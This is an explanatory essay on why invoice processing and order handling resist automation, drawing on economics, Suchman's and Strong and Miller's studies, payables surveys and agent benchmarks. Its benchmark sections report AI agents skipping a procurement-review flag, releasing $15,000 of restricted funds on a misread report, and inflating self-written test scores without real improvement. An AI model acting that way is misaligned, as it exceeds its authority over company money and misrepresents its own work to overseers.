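# Why routine business tasks resist automation: exceptions, unwritten rules and the last mile

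## Routine work, tacit knowledge and what counts as automating a job

Much of the work in offices, shops and restaurants follows a stated procedure and recurs many times a day, such as matching a supplier's invoice to the order behind it or taking an order through a drive-through speaker. Firms have been handing such work to computers for decades, and more recently to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but the handover is only partly complete. O'Bannon (2026), in *Finance Leaders Are Ready to Increase AI*, cites a report that found that 67% of finance teams already run AI in accounts payable, the function that pays a company's suppliers, but only 39% have built the operating model to use it at scale. According to PYMNTS's *Automation and AI Move Deeper Into Payment Exceptions* (2026), much payment processing happens without an employee, and people step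 in when a payment fails to clear, matches no record or needs investigating. At drive-throughs with automated ordering, crew still step in on some orders.

Meanwhile, AI has made great progress on work that very few people can do. The early 2025 Second Thoughts essay *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* opens with a joke that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, before it could reliably plan a weekend trip. In November 2026, AI did help to prove the Riemann hypothesis, while clerks were still handling invoices.

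Part of the puzzle lies in how people test AI models. A knowledge benchmark scores a model on self-contained questions with known answers. Whoever wrote each question has already gathered the relevant facts, and the rules are either given or belong to the subject as a whole, as in algebra. The model does not need to remember one question to answer the next. Second Thoughts describes a support specialist at a software firm who, by contrast, has to keep up with new bugs and fixes, learn from past cases, and judge when to ask for help and from whom. In a comment on the essay, a mathematician pointed out that settling a major conjecture also takes judgement and memory and is nothing like an exam question, so success in mathematics is evidence of more than exam skill. But a conjecture still comes with a full statement, and the rules for checking a proof do not change from one company to the next.

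### What economists mean by routine

Economists who study automation break jobs into tasks. *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Price, 2013) defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, whereas a skill is something a worker has. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) calls a task routine if machines can do it by following explicit programmed rules.

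Autor and colleagues based their prediction on how computers work. Like the punched-card loom of 1801, a computer carries out stored instructions that specify what to do in every contingency. As computing gets cheaper, firms will replace labour with machines in tasks for which someone can write such instructions. Workers will keep the other tasks and become more productive at them, because they can draw on cheap calculation and record-keeping. Autor and colleagues therefore expected "substantial substitution" in record-keeping, calculation and repetitive customer service, such as the work of bank tellers. They expected computers to complement workers in medical diagnosis, legal writing, and forming and testing hypotheses.

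The data fitted their account for the period they studied. They combined official descriptions of what American jobs involve with employment figures from 1960 to 1998. The average routine cognitive content of work fell from about the 53rd percentile of the 1960 distribution in 1970 to the 44th in 1998, and the shift was concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest. So a good deal of routine office work was automated decades ago.

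Under the economists' definition, it is nearly contradictory to ask why routine work resists automation, because any work that resists is by definition not routine. Businesses use the word more loosely, for work that follows a stated procedure and recurs often, so the question makes sense under their usage. Paying invoices is routine in the business sense, but all of it is routine in the economists' sense only if the stated procedure covers every case. Autor and colleagues already listed "responding to discrepancies" among the tasks for which computers would raise demand.

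They also warned against assuming that a machine must do everything a worker does. Cash machines took over many of a teller's functions without verifying signatures or making polite conversation. "Automating a job" can therefore mean doing all of its tasks, or enough of them that the job shrinks or turns into a different one.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

People often cannot explain how they do a task. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote, "We can know more than we can tell", a line that David Autor and colleagues quote to explain why programmers had been unable to automate some everyday tasks, such as driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque. In 2014 Autor named this obstacle Polanyi's paradox. People do such tasks with little effort, but nobody can program a computer to do them because nobody can state the rules.

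Engineers have two ways to automate a task whose rules nobody can fully state. They can simplify the surroundings until explicit rules suffice; the economist Herbert Simon observed in 1960 that controlling the environment is a substitute for flexibility. Or they can use machine learning, in which a system picks up regularities from examples without a programmer stating them, which is how language models learned to write idiomatic prose. Such a model can learn a rule that nobody has put into words, but only if the rule has left traces in something the model can read, and a rule that only three clerks at one firm know may have left hardly any.

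The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, and the kind affects what a firm can do about it. In Collins's *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the simplest kind is relational knowledge, which is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone keeps it secret, or does not mention it because they do not realise the other person needs it. Collins had studied scientists learning to build a new type of laser, and much of what they could learn only through contact with people who already knew it was relational. The office equivalent is an unwritten rule that staff follow and could state if asked. A clerk may know, for example, that a certain supplier always bills freight separately, but never have been asked about it.

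Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like knowing how to ride a bicycle, and matters little in desk work. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and Collins illustrates it with a master baker. Machines can take over much of the baker's work, but they can't judge how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable, because that standard comes from the society that eats the bread. An accounts department may face a similar problem when an old customer pays late for the third time. The firm can write down a threshold for charging interest, but it is much harder to specify when applying it would be foolish.

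Collins holds that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that collective knowledge cannot be made explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he adds that some genius may change this tomorrow. His argument predates large language models, and it is an open question whether training on a huge body of human writing gives a model some of what a person gets from living in a society. All three kinds of knowledge feel the same to a newcomer. When a clerk says "you just know", an afternoon of questions might bring the knowledge out, so tacit knowledge as such is weak evidence that a job cannot be automated.

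### Counting finished work

An exception is a case that the standard procedure does not settle, so someone must decide what to do. Suppose an order is for ten boxes, the invoice is for twelve and the warehouse signed for eleven. Software may read the invoice figure perfectly, but the invoice will still be held up until someone finds out what happened. Accuracy on one step is therefore a poor guide to how much of a job a machine has taken over.

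Three other measures come closer:

- The touchless rate is the share of invoices that a firm pays without anyone handling them, whether or not it pays them correctly.
- The intervention rate is the share of orders or conversations in which an employee has to take over from the machine.
- The end-to-end completion rate is the share of cases that go from start to finish correctly with no human help.

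Suppose a firm receives 1,000 invoices, its software pays 800 of them without human involvement, and 30 of those payments are wrong. The touchless rate is 80%, but the end-to-end completion rate is 77%, and the firm may not learn of the errors until a supplier complains. A low intervention rate can similarly overstate a system's performance, since an employee who fails to notice a wrong order does not step in. Researchers also use a stricter measure, pass^k, which counts a task as a success only if the system succeeds on all k attempts.

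### How small errors add up

A system can be accurate at each step and still fail to complete many cases. If a case takes n steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole case succeeds with probability pⁿ. With twenty steps at 98% each, that is about 67%. To complete 98% of cases, the system would need 99.9% accuracy at each step, which means removing nineteen of every twenty remaining errors. *GraphFlow* (2026), a paper on building reliable AI workflows, applies this formula to calls between a clinical workflow and another system, which had an observed success rate of 97.08% per call. Five such calls would all succeed about 86% of the time, and ten about 74%.

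The product rule assumes that steps fail independently. Without that assumption, if each of the twenty steps fails in 2% of cases, the share of cases that finish correctly can be anywhere from 60%, if no two failures fall on the same case, to 98%, if all the failures fall on the same cases. The rule's figure of 67% is near the bottom of that range, so errors that occur together usually raise the share above 67%.

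*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested the product rule on 19 models. Each model worked as an agent, a language model that acts through software tools over many steps, in simulated business software, with subtasks such as renewing an expired login or repairing a rejected request. The models passed 93% of the subtasks when given them one at a time. For chains of 20 subtasks, the product rule predicted about 41%, and the models passed 74%, excluding two groups of chains in which no model passed most of the longer versions. Some of that difference comes from lenient grading, because the grader did not check every intermediate step. The rest is probably because a model that can handle the start of a chain tends to handle the remainder. In 77% of the failed runs, the agent did all the required operations correctly but gave a wrong or incomplete final answer, and nearly all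 of those runs came from two of the simulated settings.

Dependence between steps can also make a chain less reliable than the product rule predicts. An early wrong output becomes a later step's input, and a step that works well alone may then fail. In a small pilot in *Planner-as-Router* (2026), a paper on dividing work among several models, one configuration finished 25% of its tasks where the rule predicted 77.5%. The paper calls this result preliminary and confounded, so it shows little more than that the rule can overestimate success.

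Then there is checking. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) adds a checker to the product rule. The checker flags a share c of the errors and repairs a share r of those it flags, but it also flags a share f of the correct steps and damages a share b of those. The success rate per step becomes

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

where the first term covers correct steps that survive and the second covers errors that the checker catches and fixes. Checking helps only if (1 − p)cr is larger than pfb. Suppose, in the twenty-step case, that the checker catches 80% of errors and fixes 90% of those. If it wrongly flags 2% of correct steps and spoils half of them, completion rises from 67% to 73%. If it wrongly flags 5%, completion falls to 54%. Correct steps vastly outnumber errors, so even a modest rate of false alarms is expensive.

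Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs and found that in 72% of them the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. The sample includes only failures, so it can't show how often agents correct their errors in time, and a language model annotated the runs. Results from *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), a test built on business spreadsheets, suggest that how well agents recover from errors varies a lot by model. Among financial-modelling tasks in which an agent hit an error, MiniMax M2.5 fixed at least one error in 47% but got only 9% fully right. Claude Opus 4.6 fixed at least one error in 50% and got 45% fully right.

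### The last mile

When errors and exceptions occur mostly in recognisable kinds of case, a firm can automate the common cases and send the rest to people. The part of the job that still needs people is its last mile. The phrase comes from telecommunications and delivery, where the final stretch to each customer's door costs far more per customer than the trunk line or the motorway.

In *Ghost Work*, Gray and Suri (2019) use the term more broadly to mean "the gap between what a person can do and what a computer can do". Mary Gray, an anthropologist, and Siddharth Suri, a computer scientist, spent five years studying people who do small online tasks for pay, often stepping in when a seemingly automatic system fails. In one example, an Uber driver shaves off his beard, the morning's selfie no longer matches the photo on file, and the software suspends his account. A worker in Hyderabad then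 has a few seconds to compare the two pictures and click "okay". Gray and Suri estimate that one in 100 US pickups, or roughly 13,000 a day, depends on such an exchange.

They use cases like this to argue that the wish to eliminate human labour keeps creating new tasks for humans, which they call the paradox of automation's last mile. When a new system runs into problems that its builders did not foresee, people handle them, and their answers help to train the software. By the time the software can solve these problems, the builders have moved on to a more ambitious use with problems of its own. Gray had described this "moving frontier" earlier, in the Social Media Collective's *The paradox of automation's "last mile"* (2015), and acknowledged that people lose the work of solving problems once it is automated.

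This claim is about the economy as a whole, so it could hold even if any single last mile came to an end. A company could reach the point where no invoice needs a clerk and, in the same year, hire people to oversee an AI system that negotiates with suppliers. Gray and Suri's interviews and surveys from the United States and India show that the leftover work was real and widespread in the 2010s. They cannot show that it will never run out, and on that point the book alternates between "always generates new tasks" and the more careful statement that nobody can be sure the last mile will ever be complete. *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) takes the stronger position that human evaluation, auditing and exception handling are a lasting input to production, but its model assumes that permanence. Only records of a particular job can show whether its exceptions dwindle, and how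 fast.

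## Paying supplier invoices

Accounts payable is a good place to look for such records. Companies have been automating it for decades, research firms survey it every year, and most of the work follows a stated procedure: check that the company owes the money, record what it was for, and pay on time.

### Reading the invoice and identifying the supplier

*Inside the Noise* (Riedewald, 2026) uses a made-up invoice in which ABC HVAC Inc. of Boston charges a property-management company $1,000 for work on two buildings. Mirek Riedewald is a computer scientist at Northeastern University who also works with PredictAP, which sells invoice software to the property business.

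Capture turns the image of an invoice into data. Optical character recognition (OCR) converts the pixels into text, and other software labels each piece, identifying "5-March-2026", for example, as the invoice date rather than the due date. Almost all the information needed at this stage is on the page, but the software may still have to infer what it means. If a supplier works in both the United States and Canada, 5-3-2026 could mean March 5 or May 3. On a blurry scan, OCR can turn "5.0 @50", meaning five hours at $50, into "SO OSO". A system can recover the figures by using the fact that their product must equal the $250 on the same line. Older software used a template for each layout, and even a small layout change could cause errors. Riedewald credits language models with transforming this step.

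The company must then work out which supplier in its own records sent the invoice. The invoice gives the supplier's name, but the accounting system needs a vendor code, which the company made up and the supplier doesn't know. Names also vary. *Why "Good Enough" Invoice Automation Is Quietly Costing You Millions*, by SunTec India, a firm that processes invoices for clients, describes a supplier that appears as "Acme Logistics Pvt. Ltd." in one system and "Acme Logistics" in another, so the software flags valid invoices as errors. Two payees can also share a name and differ only in a phone number or part of an address.

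### Three-way matching

Three-way matching compares the invoice with two of the company's own records. The purchase order shows what the company agreed to buy and at what price, and the goods receipt shows what arrived. If all three agree, or differ by less than a set tolerance, software can pass the invoice without involving anyone. The software has little to infer if the invoice carries an order number and someone has entered the receipt. If the order number is missing, the software must infer the likely order from the supplier, the items and the amounts.

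Real purchases are often messier than one order, one delivery and one invoice. *BPI Challenge 2019* is a public log of purchases at some of the 60 subsidiaries of a multinational paint company based in the Netherlands, released for a data-analysis contest. It covers 251,734 order lines from 76,349 purchase orders, with 1,595,923 recorded events of 42 kinds, or about six events per line. The log includes 607 human users and 20 automated ones.

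The organisers sort the order lines into four flows. In the first, the invoice must follow the goods receipt. In the second, the invoice may come first, but the system blocks it until the goods arrive. The third needs no goods receipt, so the company matches only the order and the invoice. The fourth covers consignment stock, for which the company handles invoices in a separate process. Cases also differ a lot within a flow. A year's rent is a single order line with twelve receipts and twelve invoices, each for a twelfth of the total. A line for logistics services may have hundreds of receipts.

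The number of possible paths grows quickly with the number of deliveries. If an order arrives in n deliveries, each with one receipt and one invoice, and invoices may come before goods, there are (2n)!/(n!)² possible sequences of receipts and invoices. Three deliveries allow 20 sequences, and twelve allow about 2.7 million. If the number of invoices may never exceed the number of receipts at any point, the count falls by a factor of n + 1, to 5 for three deliveries and 208,012 for twelve.

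A programmer can handle all of these sequences with one rule that compares running totals of goods received and money invoiced. But the rule doesn't determine what the company should do when the totals disagree, and the records can change while the work is under way. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose AI agents, includes a task with six invoices in which someone corrects a goods receipt partway through to account for rejected units. The correction creates a quantity discrepancy in an invoice that would otherwise have matched, and an agent that relies on its first reading of the records would pay for goods the company sent back.

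### Account coding

Account coding assigns each cost to an account in the general ledger, the company's master record of its finances. A property company also assigns the cost to a building. The ABC invoice gives one total for two buildings, so someone has to find out how to divide that total, perhaps from an email, a shop receipt or a phone call with the contractor.

In *More Than Meets the Eye* (2026), Riedewald separates "OCR fields", such as the invoice date, from "prediction fields", such as the vendor code, the property code and the ledger account. Software can read the OCR fields off the page, but the prediction fields almost never appear there because the supplier doesn't know how the customer organises its books. Some fields fall in between. For example, a company might use the supplier's invoice number for one supplier and make up its own for another.

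A company that codes 100,000 invoices a year has plenty of past examples, but a model may not be able to learn the coding rules from them, because different rules can produce the same record. Riedewald gives the example of an invoice for tea, cookies and plates at $10 each, recorded as $20 in account A1 and $10 in account A2. A1 may be for food and A2 for tableware. But the totals would be the same if the cookies or the tea had gone to A2 instead of the plates, or if the company split every purchase two to one between two departments.

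More examples can rule out some explanations but still leave others. Suppose a later invoice lists tea at $10 and plates at $15, and the record shows $10 in A1 and $15 in A2. If the company used the same rule both times, tea belongs in A1 and plates in A2, so the cookies must have gone to A1, which rules out the two-to-one split. But A2 could still be for tableware or for anything inedible, and those two rules would put a box of light bulbs in different accounts.

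The example is harder than many real invoices because all three prices are the same. If the prices were $8, $11 and $14, the account totals would show which item went to which account, but not why. Clerks also differ in how they code purchases, so the past invoices a model learns from may include the same purchase coded in two ways, with no explanation of either. Yet someone at the company could probably state the rule in a sentence. In Collins's terms, this is relational knowledge, which is tacit only because nobody has passed it on.

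Riedewald concludes that off-the-shelf language models can't code invoices because they lack information about a particular company's suppliers, buildings and accounts. He suggests giving the model well-chosen past invoices as examples or training it further on the company's data, and he praises PredictAP for moving beyond OCR. He has a stake in this conclusion. He discloses on his essay page, *Opinion Corner*, that he has worked with PredictAP since 2021 and spent a year's sabbatical on its engineering team. PredictAP's team page lists him under data science.

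The tea example is sound regardless of who pays its author, but it doesn't show how often such ambiguity arises, and Riedewald gives no accuracy figures. PredictAP reports accuracy of over 90% for the in-house tool that its product grew out of, but doesn't define accuracy. As Riedewald points out in *Inside the Noise*, the definition can greatly change the score. Suppose the correct coding charges $10 to building P1 and account A1, and $20 to building P2 and account A2, and a model swaps the two buildings. The model scores 0% if every part of a line has to be right, but 100% if the grader checks only that the right buildings and accounts appear.

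### Approval and payment

Workflow software can read the amount on an invoice and send the invoice to whoever has the authority to approve it. This works only if the approval rules in the system are current. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on tracing agents' mistakes back to their instructions, describes a case where the rules are out of date. An agent receives a $45,000 consulting invoice. The written procedure lets it use the standard process for anything under $50,000, but nobody has updated the document to reflect current policy, which requires the procurement department to review anything over $25,000.

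The amount on the invoice matches the order, so the agent treats the match as complete. The records it has already retrieved show that the supplier is flagged for procurement review and that procurement hasn't yet approved the order. But the procedure doesn't include checking the flag, so the agent ignores it. The invoice therefore counts as touchless, whereas an experienced clerk might well have noticed the problem and made it an exception.

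Once someone has approved an invoice, software can schedule the payment, but it needs the right date and amount. The due date on the invoice may be wrong if the contract allows 30 days. The total may also include charges the company has already paid. In an example from *Inside the Noise*, a supplier bills a customer on 1 February and has not been paid by 1 March, so it includes the February charges in its March invoice. The customer pays the February invoice on 2 March. When a clerk submits the March invoice on 15 March, it accurately shows what the supplier believed it was owed on 1 March, but paying the total would mean paying the February charges twice.

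### Where exceptions come from

Xavier Olivera, an analyst at the research firm The Hackett Group, argues in *Invoice Processing Maturity* (2026) that automation rates level off because the invoices left over are systematically harder than the rest. They involve services, partial deliveries, price changes, freight, taxes, credits and disputes. Olivera gives no figures for this, but the list is much like SunTec India's.

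Some of these exceptions come from bad data and others from unwritten rules. The table sorts them roughly, based on judgement, because neither Olivera nor SunTec India counts exceptions by cause.

| Exception | What typically happened | Main source of the difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Missing order number | The supplier left it off, or the buyer never passed it on | Bad data |
| Missing goods receipt | The goods came and nobody recorded them, or they are still on the way | Bad data or timing |
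| Price variance | The order contains an old price, or the supplier overcharged | Bad data; whether to let a small difference go may be an unwritten rule |
| Quantity variance | The supplier sent too few, or the warehouse miscounted or rejected some | Bad data or a real dispute |
| Split shipment | 10,000 units arrive in three deliveries with three invoices | Software that expects one invoice per order |
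| Milestone billing | The supplier bills 40% up front, 30% midway and 30% at the end | Often an unwritten rule about who decides that a milestone is complete |
| Tax treatment | The right rate depends on the place, the item and the date | Written law that the software has out of date or misapplies |
| No purchase order | Someone phoned a contractor | Unwritten rules about who approves the cost and which account bears it |

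A more capable model would help more with some of these problems than with others. If the warehouse never recorded how many boxes arrived, a model can't work out the number by reasoning, so someone has to ask. Bad data usually has to be fixed permanently outside the payables department. Olivera suggests that repeated price mismatches from one supplier point to a faulty contract or supplier record, and that frequent quantity mismatches point to poor receiving.

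Unwritten rules are harder to find by looking for errors, because the data may be correct. An invoice can show a late fee accurately without showing whether the customer pays late fees. Riedewald mentions companies whose policy is never to pay them but that may still make exceptions. The next section covers what clerks know that lets them settle such cases.

Both Olivera and Riedewald favour systems that estimate how likely each answer is to be right and send the doubtful ones to a person. In *Learning from Accountants* (2026), Riedewald reports that PredictAP does this for the supplier, the property and the account, and retrains its models every day on customers' corrections. He expects the share of invoices that need much human work to shrink as a result, but describes two difficulties. First, the system must learn quickly enough that clerks don't have to keep correcting the same error,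 but not so quickly that it copies a one-off mistake. Second, a confidence of 90% should mean that the system is right in nine out of ten comparable cases, but invoices differ in so many ways that it is unclear which cases are comparable.

### How many invoices go through untouched

Many published touchless rates come from companies that sell invoice software or services, and they contradict one another. SunTec India cites claims of 90–95%, and traces a 95% figure to a report that presents it as a goal. The research firm Ardent Partners has surveyed payables departments for two decades and gives its sample sizes, although software vendors sponsor its reports and respondents report their own numbers. Its founder, Andrew Bartolini, gives the figures for 2024 in *Accounts Payable Metrics that Matter in 2025* (2025), for 2025 in *The State of ePayables 2025* (2025) and for 2026 in *AP in 2026*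 (2026).

| Survey | Respondents | Touchless rate | Exception rate | Invoices with a purchase order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 212 | 32.6% | 14% | not given |
| 2025 | 204 | 35.4% | 18.4% | 65.4% |
| 2026 | 194 | 38.3% | 19.9% | 65.4% |

The 14% exception rate for 2024, which SunTec India repeats, is probably wrong. Ardent calls the fifth of companies with the lowest costs and fastest processing "best-in-class". In 2024 these companies had exceptions on 9% of invoices and the others on 22%, which gives a weighted average of 0.2 × 9% + 0.8 × 22% = 19.4%. An average of 14% would require about three-fifths of companies to be best-in-class instead of one-fifth. The same calculation for 2025 gives 18.9%, close to the published 18.4%. The exception rate has therefore probably stayed at just under a fifth of invoices, rather than falling sharply in 2024 and then rising again.

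The touchless rate rose by almost six points over the two years, though some of that may be chance because there were only about 200 respondents a year. But the average time to process an invoice increased from 8.2 days in 2025 to 11.6 in 2026.

The two rates for 2026 add up to only 58.2%. If no exception goes through untouched, people also handle the other 41.8% of invoices, which are not exceptions. These make up about two-thirds of the invoices that people handle. Someone keys them in, codes them or approves them because the company has not automated that step. In 2025 only 22% of departments had fully automated invoice checking, 41% had fully automated approvals, and 4% had fully automated the handling of exceptions. In 2026 fewer than half of suppliers sent their invoices electronically, a practice that some governments now require, as a later section describes. Much of the human work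 in accounts payable is therefore weak evidence about the limits of AI.

Touchless rates also depend on which invoices one counts. If a share s of invoices have a purchase order, and the touchless rate is a for those and b for the rest, the overall rate is

T = sa + (1 − s)b

Invoices without an order have nothing to match against, so their rate, b, is probably low. If b is zero, Ardent's 2026 rate of 38.3% for all invoices implies a rate of 59% for invoices with an order (38.3 / 65.4). If b is 10%, that rate is 53%. A software vendor could therefore truthfully quote either 38% or more than 50% for the same customers.

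In 2025 the best-in-class companies processed 51% of invoices untouched, against 29% for the others. They also had purchase orders for 84% of their invoices, against 47.3%. By the same calculation, if invoices without an order never go through untouched, each group processes about 61% of its invoices with an order untouched, and the whole gap comes from the share of invoices that have one. This is only a rough guide, because the two groups' shares of invoices with an order do not average to the 65.4% that Bartolini reports for the full sample. But it suggests that getting staff to raise an order before they buy can matter as much as better invoice software.

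The Hackett Group reported an average touchless rate of 60% in November 2025 among customers of the payables software it had rated. Those companies had already invested in automation, so they should do better than the average company. The figure is close to what Ardent's survey implies for invoices with a purchase order, but the two are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

SunTec India analysed more than 250,000 invoices for clients in 2025 and found exception rates of 10–12% in routine work and 18–20% in complex cases, such as split deliveries and invoices in several currencies. It sells human help with invoices, so it has a reason to stress how many go wrong. Neither its counts nor the surveys of managers show what share of the invoices processed without human intervention should have been paid.

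### How language models do on invoice work

Language models check invoices well when they are given the rules. *Better Bill GPT* (2025) compared several models with lawyers and billing specialists at reviewing law firms' invoices against written billing guidelines. The best model correctly decided whether to approve an invoice 92% of the time, while experienced lawyers reached at most 72%. The top models were also better at identifying which individual lines broke the guidelines. Their F-score, which penalizes both missed problems and false alarms, was 81%, against 43% for the best group of people. The lawyers took three to five minutes per invoice, while the fastest model took under four seconds.

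Scores are much lower when a model has to find the relevant rule among a company's files. For *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), 42 accounting experts wrote 160 tasks set in ten invented companies. Of these, 26 are data-entry tasks, which involve posting supplier bills, invoices and journal entries. Claude Fable 5 did best of the nine models on the data-entry tasks, meeting 58.6% of the grading criteria. No model got more than 2.6% of the 160 tasks right on all eight attempts.

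Models would probably score higher than this on an ordinary day's invoices, because Benchek and colleagues chose tasks on which three earlier models had scored badly. They also left out any task that required asking a colleague a question, although a clerk would settle many invoices that way.

In an example from a practice set, a law firm had recorded $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees as an expense instead of as costs advanced for a client. The model Muse Spark 1.1 found the bills and the ledger entries but never opened the addendum that showed how to record the fees. It then took the zero balance in the client-advances account as evidence that nothing was wrong.

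More often, the models found the right documents and misapplied them. Among 74 low-scoring runs by the three best models, between 59% and 79% of each model's failures were reasoning errors, and none came from misusing the software. In one run, Claude Fable 5 had all the information it needed but treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted money.

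*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to Riedewald's problem, in which the rules are not in the files. Each model had to build an agent that checks supplier invoices against contracts and company policy. A second language model played a business user who knew the policy but revealed the details only when asked. Srivastava and colleagues then ran the finished agent on 60 new invoices. Each model built three agents independently, and its score for each invoice was the lowest of the three, so a model did well only if all three agents did.

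Claude Opus 5 scored 97% in one set-up, which shows that a model can learn a company's rules by asking and turn them into a working invoice checker. But it did not do this reliably. It scored 26% in the same set-up when it was also told to write its own tests and improve the agent. GPT-5.5 scored 81% with OpenAI's own coding software but at most 11% with the researchers' software. A single unusable agent reduces the whole task's score to zero, so some of the low scores may reflect one bad attempt out of three.

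The models also judged their own work poorly. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 revised its invoice checker and its score on its own tests rose by 55 points, but its score on the real test did not change. Across the benchmark's seven tasks, only one of which concerns invoices, Claude Opus 5 uncovered just 65% of the requirements that the simulated user withheld. That user had the complete policy and was available to answer questions, whereas a clerk may not think of a rule until an invoice breaks it.

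## What accounting clerks do that the procedure does not say

A case that goes wrong can show what clerks know beyond the stated procedure. *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (Suchman, 1983) describes one such case from an accounting office that controlled payments for several sites of a large corporation. Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, studied the office in the summer of 1979, when computer scientists hoped to automate offices by programming their procedures. She recorded the staff's conversations as they worked, because people who describe their work afterwards tend to make it sound tidier than it was.

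The office's procedure had seven steps and amounted to the three-way match described in the previous section. After payment, the clerk filed the invoice, the purchase order and the receiving document behind a copy of the cheque. If the goods came in instalments, the clerk noted each payment in the margin of the order and put the order back in a temporary file until the next instalment came.

### An invoice for items 6 and 7

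The case began when a past-due invoice arrived for items 6 and 7 of an eight-item order. The supplier said this payment would complete the order. The auditing clerk, K, searched the files and found that the purchase order was missing. The receiving document showed that all eight items had arrived, but the paid file held only two invoices for the order, one for item 3 and one for item 8. According to these records, the company still owed money for six items, but the supplier was asking for payment for only two.

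K and her supervisor, R, first concluded that there must be another record of payment for items 1, 2, 4 and 5. K had searched by order number because she had no other invoice numbers or dates, so she now fetched the supplier's whole folder of paid invoices. While R went through it, K remembered the supplier's employee telling her that the number after the order number on the past-due invoice meant it was the third bill for that order. She counted the invoice for item 3 as the first, the invoice for item 8 as the second and the past-due invoice as the third, which would mean there was no other invoice to find.

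R did not pursue this. He asked whether the missing purchase order might be in the "problem pile" on a shelf, and K went to check, though she did not recall seeing it there. She then looked again at the papers she already had and noticed that the invoice for item 8 was page 2 and that page 1 was missing.

K used the tax to work out what had been on page 1 of the invoice. Page 2 listed three units of item 8 at $156, but the tax was $117. Even if $156 was the price of each unit, that would be a tax rate of 25%. At 6%, for example, $117 would be the tax on $1,950 of purchases. Page 1 must therefore have listed other goods, and items 1, 2, 4 and 5 were the obvious candidates because their packing slips were in the same bundle of papers. The company had already paid this invoice, which explained why the supplier considered items 6 and 7 the last ones outstanding.

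K and R still had no proof. R told K to phone the supplier and offer to pay for items 6 and 7 in exchange for page 1.

Under the procedure, a clerk audits an invoice with all the papers in hand. K and R didn't have all the papers, and most of their work was finding out what the missing ones would have shown. Suchman writes that once staff have established what happened, they pay as though the record were complete and fill in the documents afterwards. She does not think they are faking anything, because their job is to produce files that outside auditors can follow at any time. She concludes that the orderly record is a product of the staff's work, and that procedures set out "what things should come to, and not necessarily how they should arrive there".

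A finished file also doesn't show the work behind it. If page 1 arrived and K filed it, the folder would look much like that of an order that had gone smoothly, and nothing in it would record that the tax had been the decisive clue. A new clerk or a machine-learning model that learned the job only from completed files would have few examples of how to handle such a case.

### What designers took the procedure to be

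To a computer scientist, a procedure is a fixed series of steps that reliably produces a result. Suchman found that office workers used the word more loosely, for a partial list of possible actions and desired outcomes. The difference mattered because designers were treating office procedures as a description of office work. Software built on that assumption would have a place for the order, the receipt and the invoice, but would not help anyone find out why one of them was missing. Clerks would have to work that out themselves before typing in the result. Suchman accepts that such software could make records more standard and speed up routine data processing.

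Suchman recommended that designers instead build tools for the investigation itself. For example, K might have benefited from a way to search all of a supplier's papers by item or amount. But Suchman considered full automation of such work "neither possible nor desirable".

One invoice is limited evidence for this. She chose the episode because it illustrates her point clearly, and she calls the study suggestive rather than exhaustive. The episode can't show whether K spent most of her week on such puzzles or dealt with one a month.

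### How common exceptions were at one manufacturer

Strong and Miller (1995), in *Exceptions and Exception Handling in Computerized Information Processes*, provide counts, though for incoming customer orders rather than invoices. They studied a Fortune 100 company that built large custom electronic systems and handled about 100,000 orders a year, each with about 250 pieces of information. Computers chose the factories and set the shipping dates. The company meant the process to run with little human help, but it employed 100 order processors to check the orders and fix problems. Strong and Miller interviewed managers, specialists and expert processors, watched the work for eight days, and used company records, including data on about 1,000 orders.

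Strong and Miller found eight major types of exception, counting as an exception anything that the computer cannot process correctly without a person. Three types each affected 1% or 2% of orders, and the other five each affected between 10% and 100%. Scheduling affected every order, because the computer picked only the month and an order processor picked the week. Choosing the week was an ordinary step that nobody had automated, rather than a case that the standard procedure failed to settle.

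The software assigned a component to the wrong factory in between a quarter and a half of orders, because it still followed rules from before the company opened some factories and merged others. It also ignored the requirement that components for the same cabinet come from the same factory. Order processors therefore read every line of every order, which went fairly quickly because they knew what kinds of mistake to expect. About 8% of orders, or 8,000 a year, still left the process with problems that caused trouble later in the factory or at the customer's site.

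Were these exceptions errors, or a normal part of doing business? Strong and Miller found both. The wrong factory assignments were errors that the company could fix by updating its software. Three other kinds of exception arose because people in the business wanted different things:

- Sales staff had targets to meet, so they submitted "soft" orders that named the right product but left out details. Official policy allowed only complete orders, but the factory also had reason to start on incomplete ones when it was short of work.
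- Contracts barred customers from changing an order within 30 days of delivery. The company could not enforce this, because a customer could always refuse to accept the goods.
- The company officially processed orders first come, first served. In practice salespeople phoned ahead to ask for priority, and the order processor weighed the customer, the value of the order and past experience with that salesperson. There was an undocumented list of important customers, which order processors knew from experience.

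Management had built the official policies into the software, but people still changed their orders, and staff now had to resubmit some of the revised orders as if they were new. Novices took longer to find out whom to favour because they had to ask around. Experts processed one and a half times as many orders as novices.

The study covered a single company, which also paid for the research, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. But the reasons for the exceptions also apply outside electronics. Many firms have sales targets, impatient customers and software older than their current organisational structure.

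### Gaps that have good reasons

Some blanks in the soft orders were harmless. For example, the factory did not need a delivery address until the product was ready to ship. In *„Gute“ organisatorische Gründe für „schlechte“ Krankenakten*, a German translation of a 1967 chapter, Garfinkel (2000) argues that whole filing systems can be full of gaps for good reasons.

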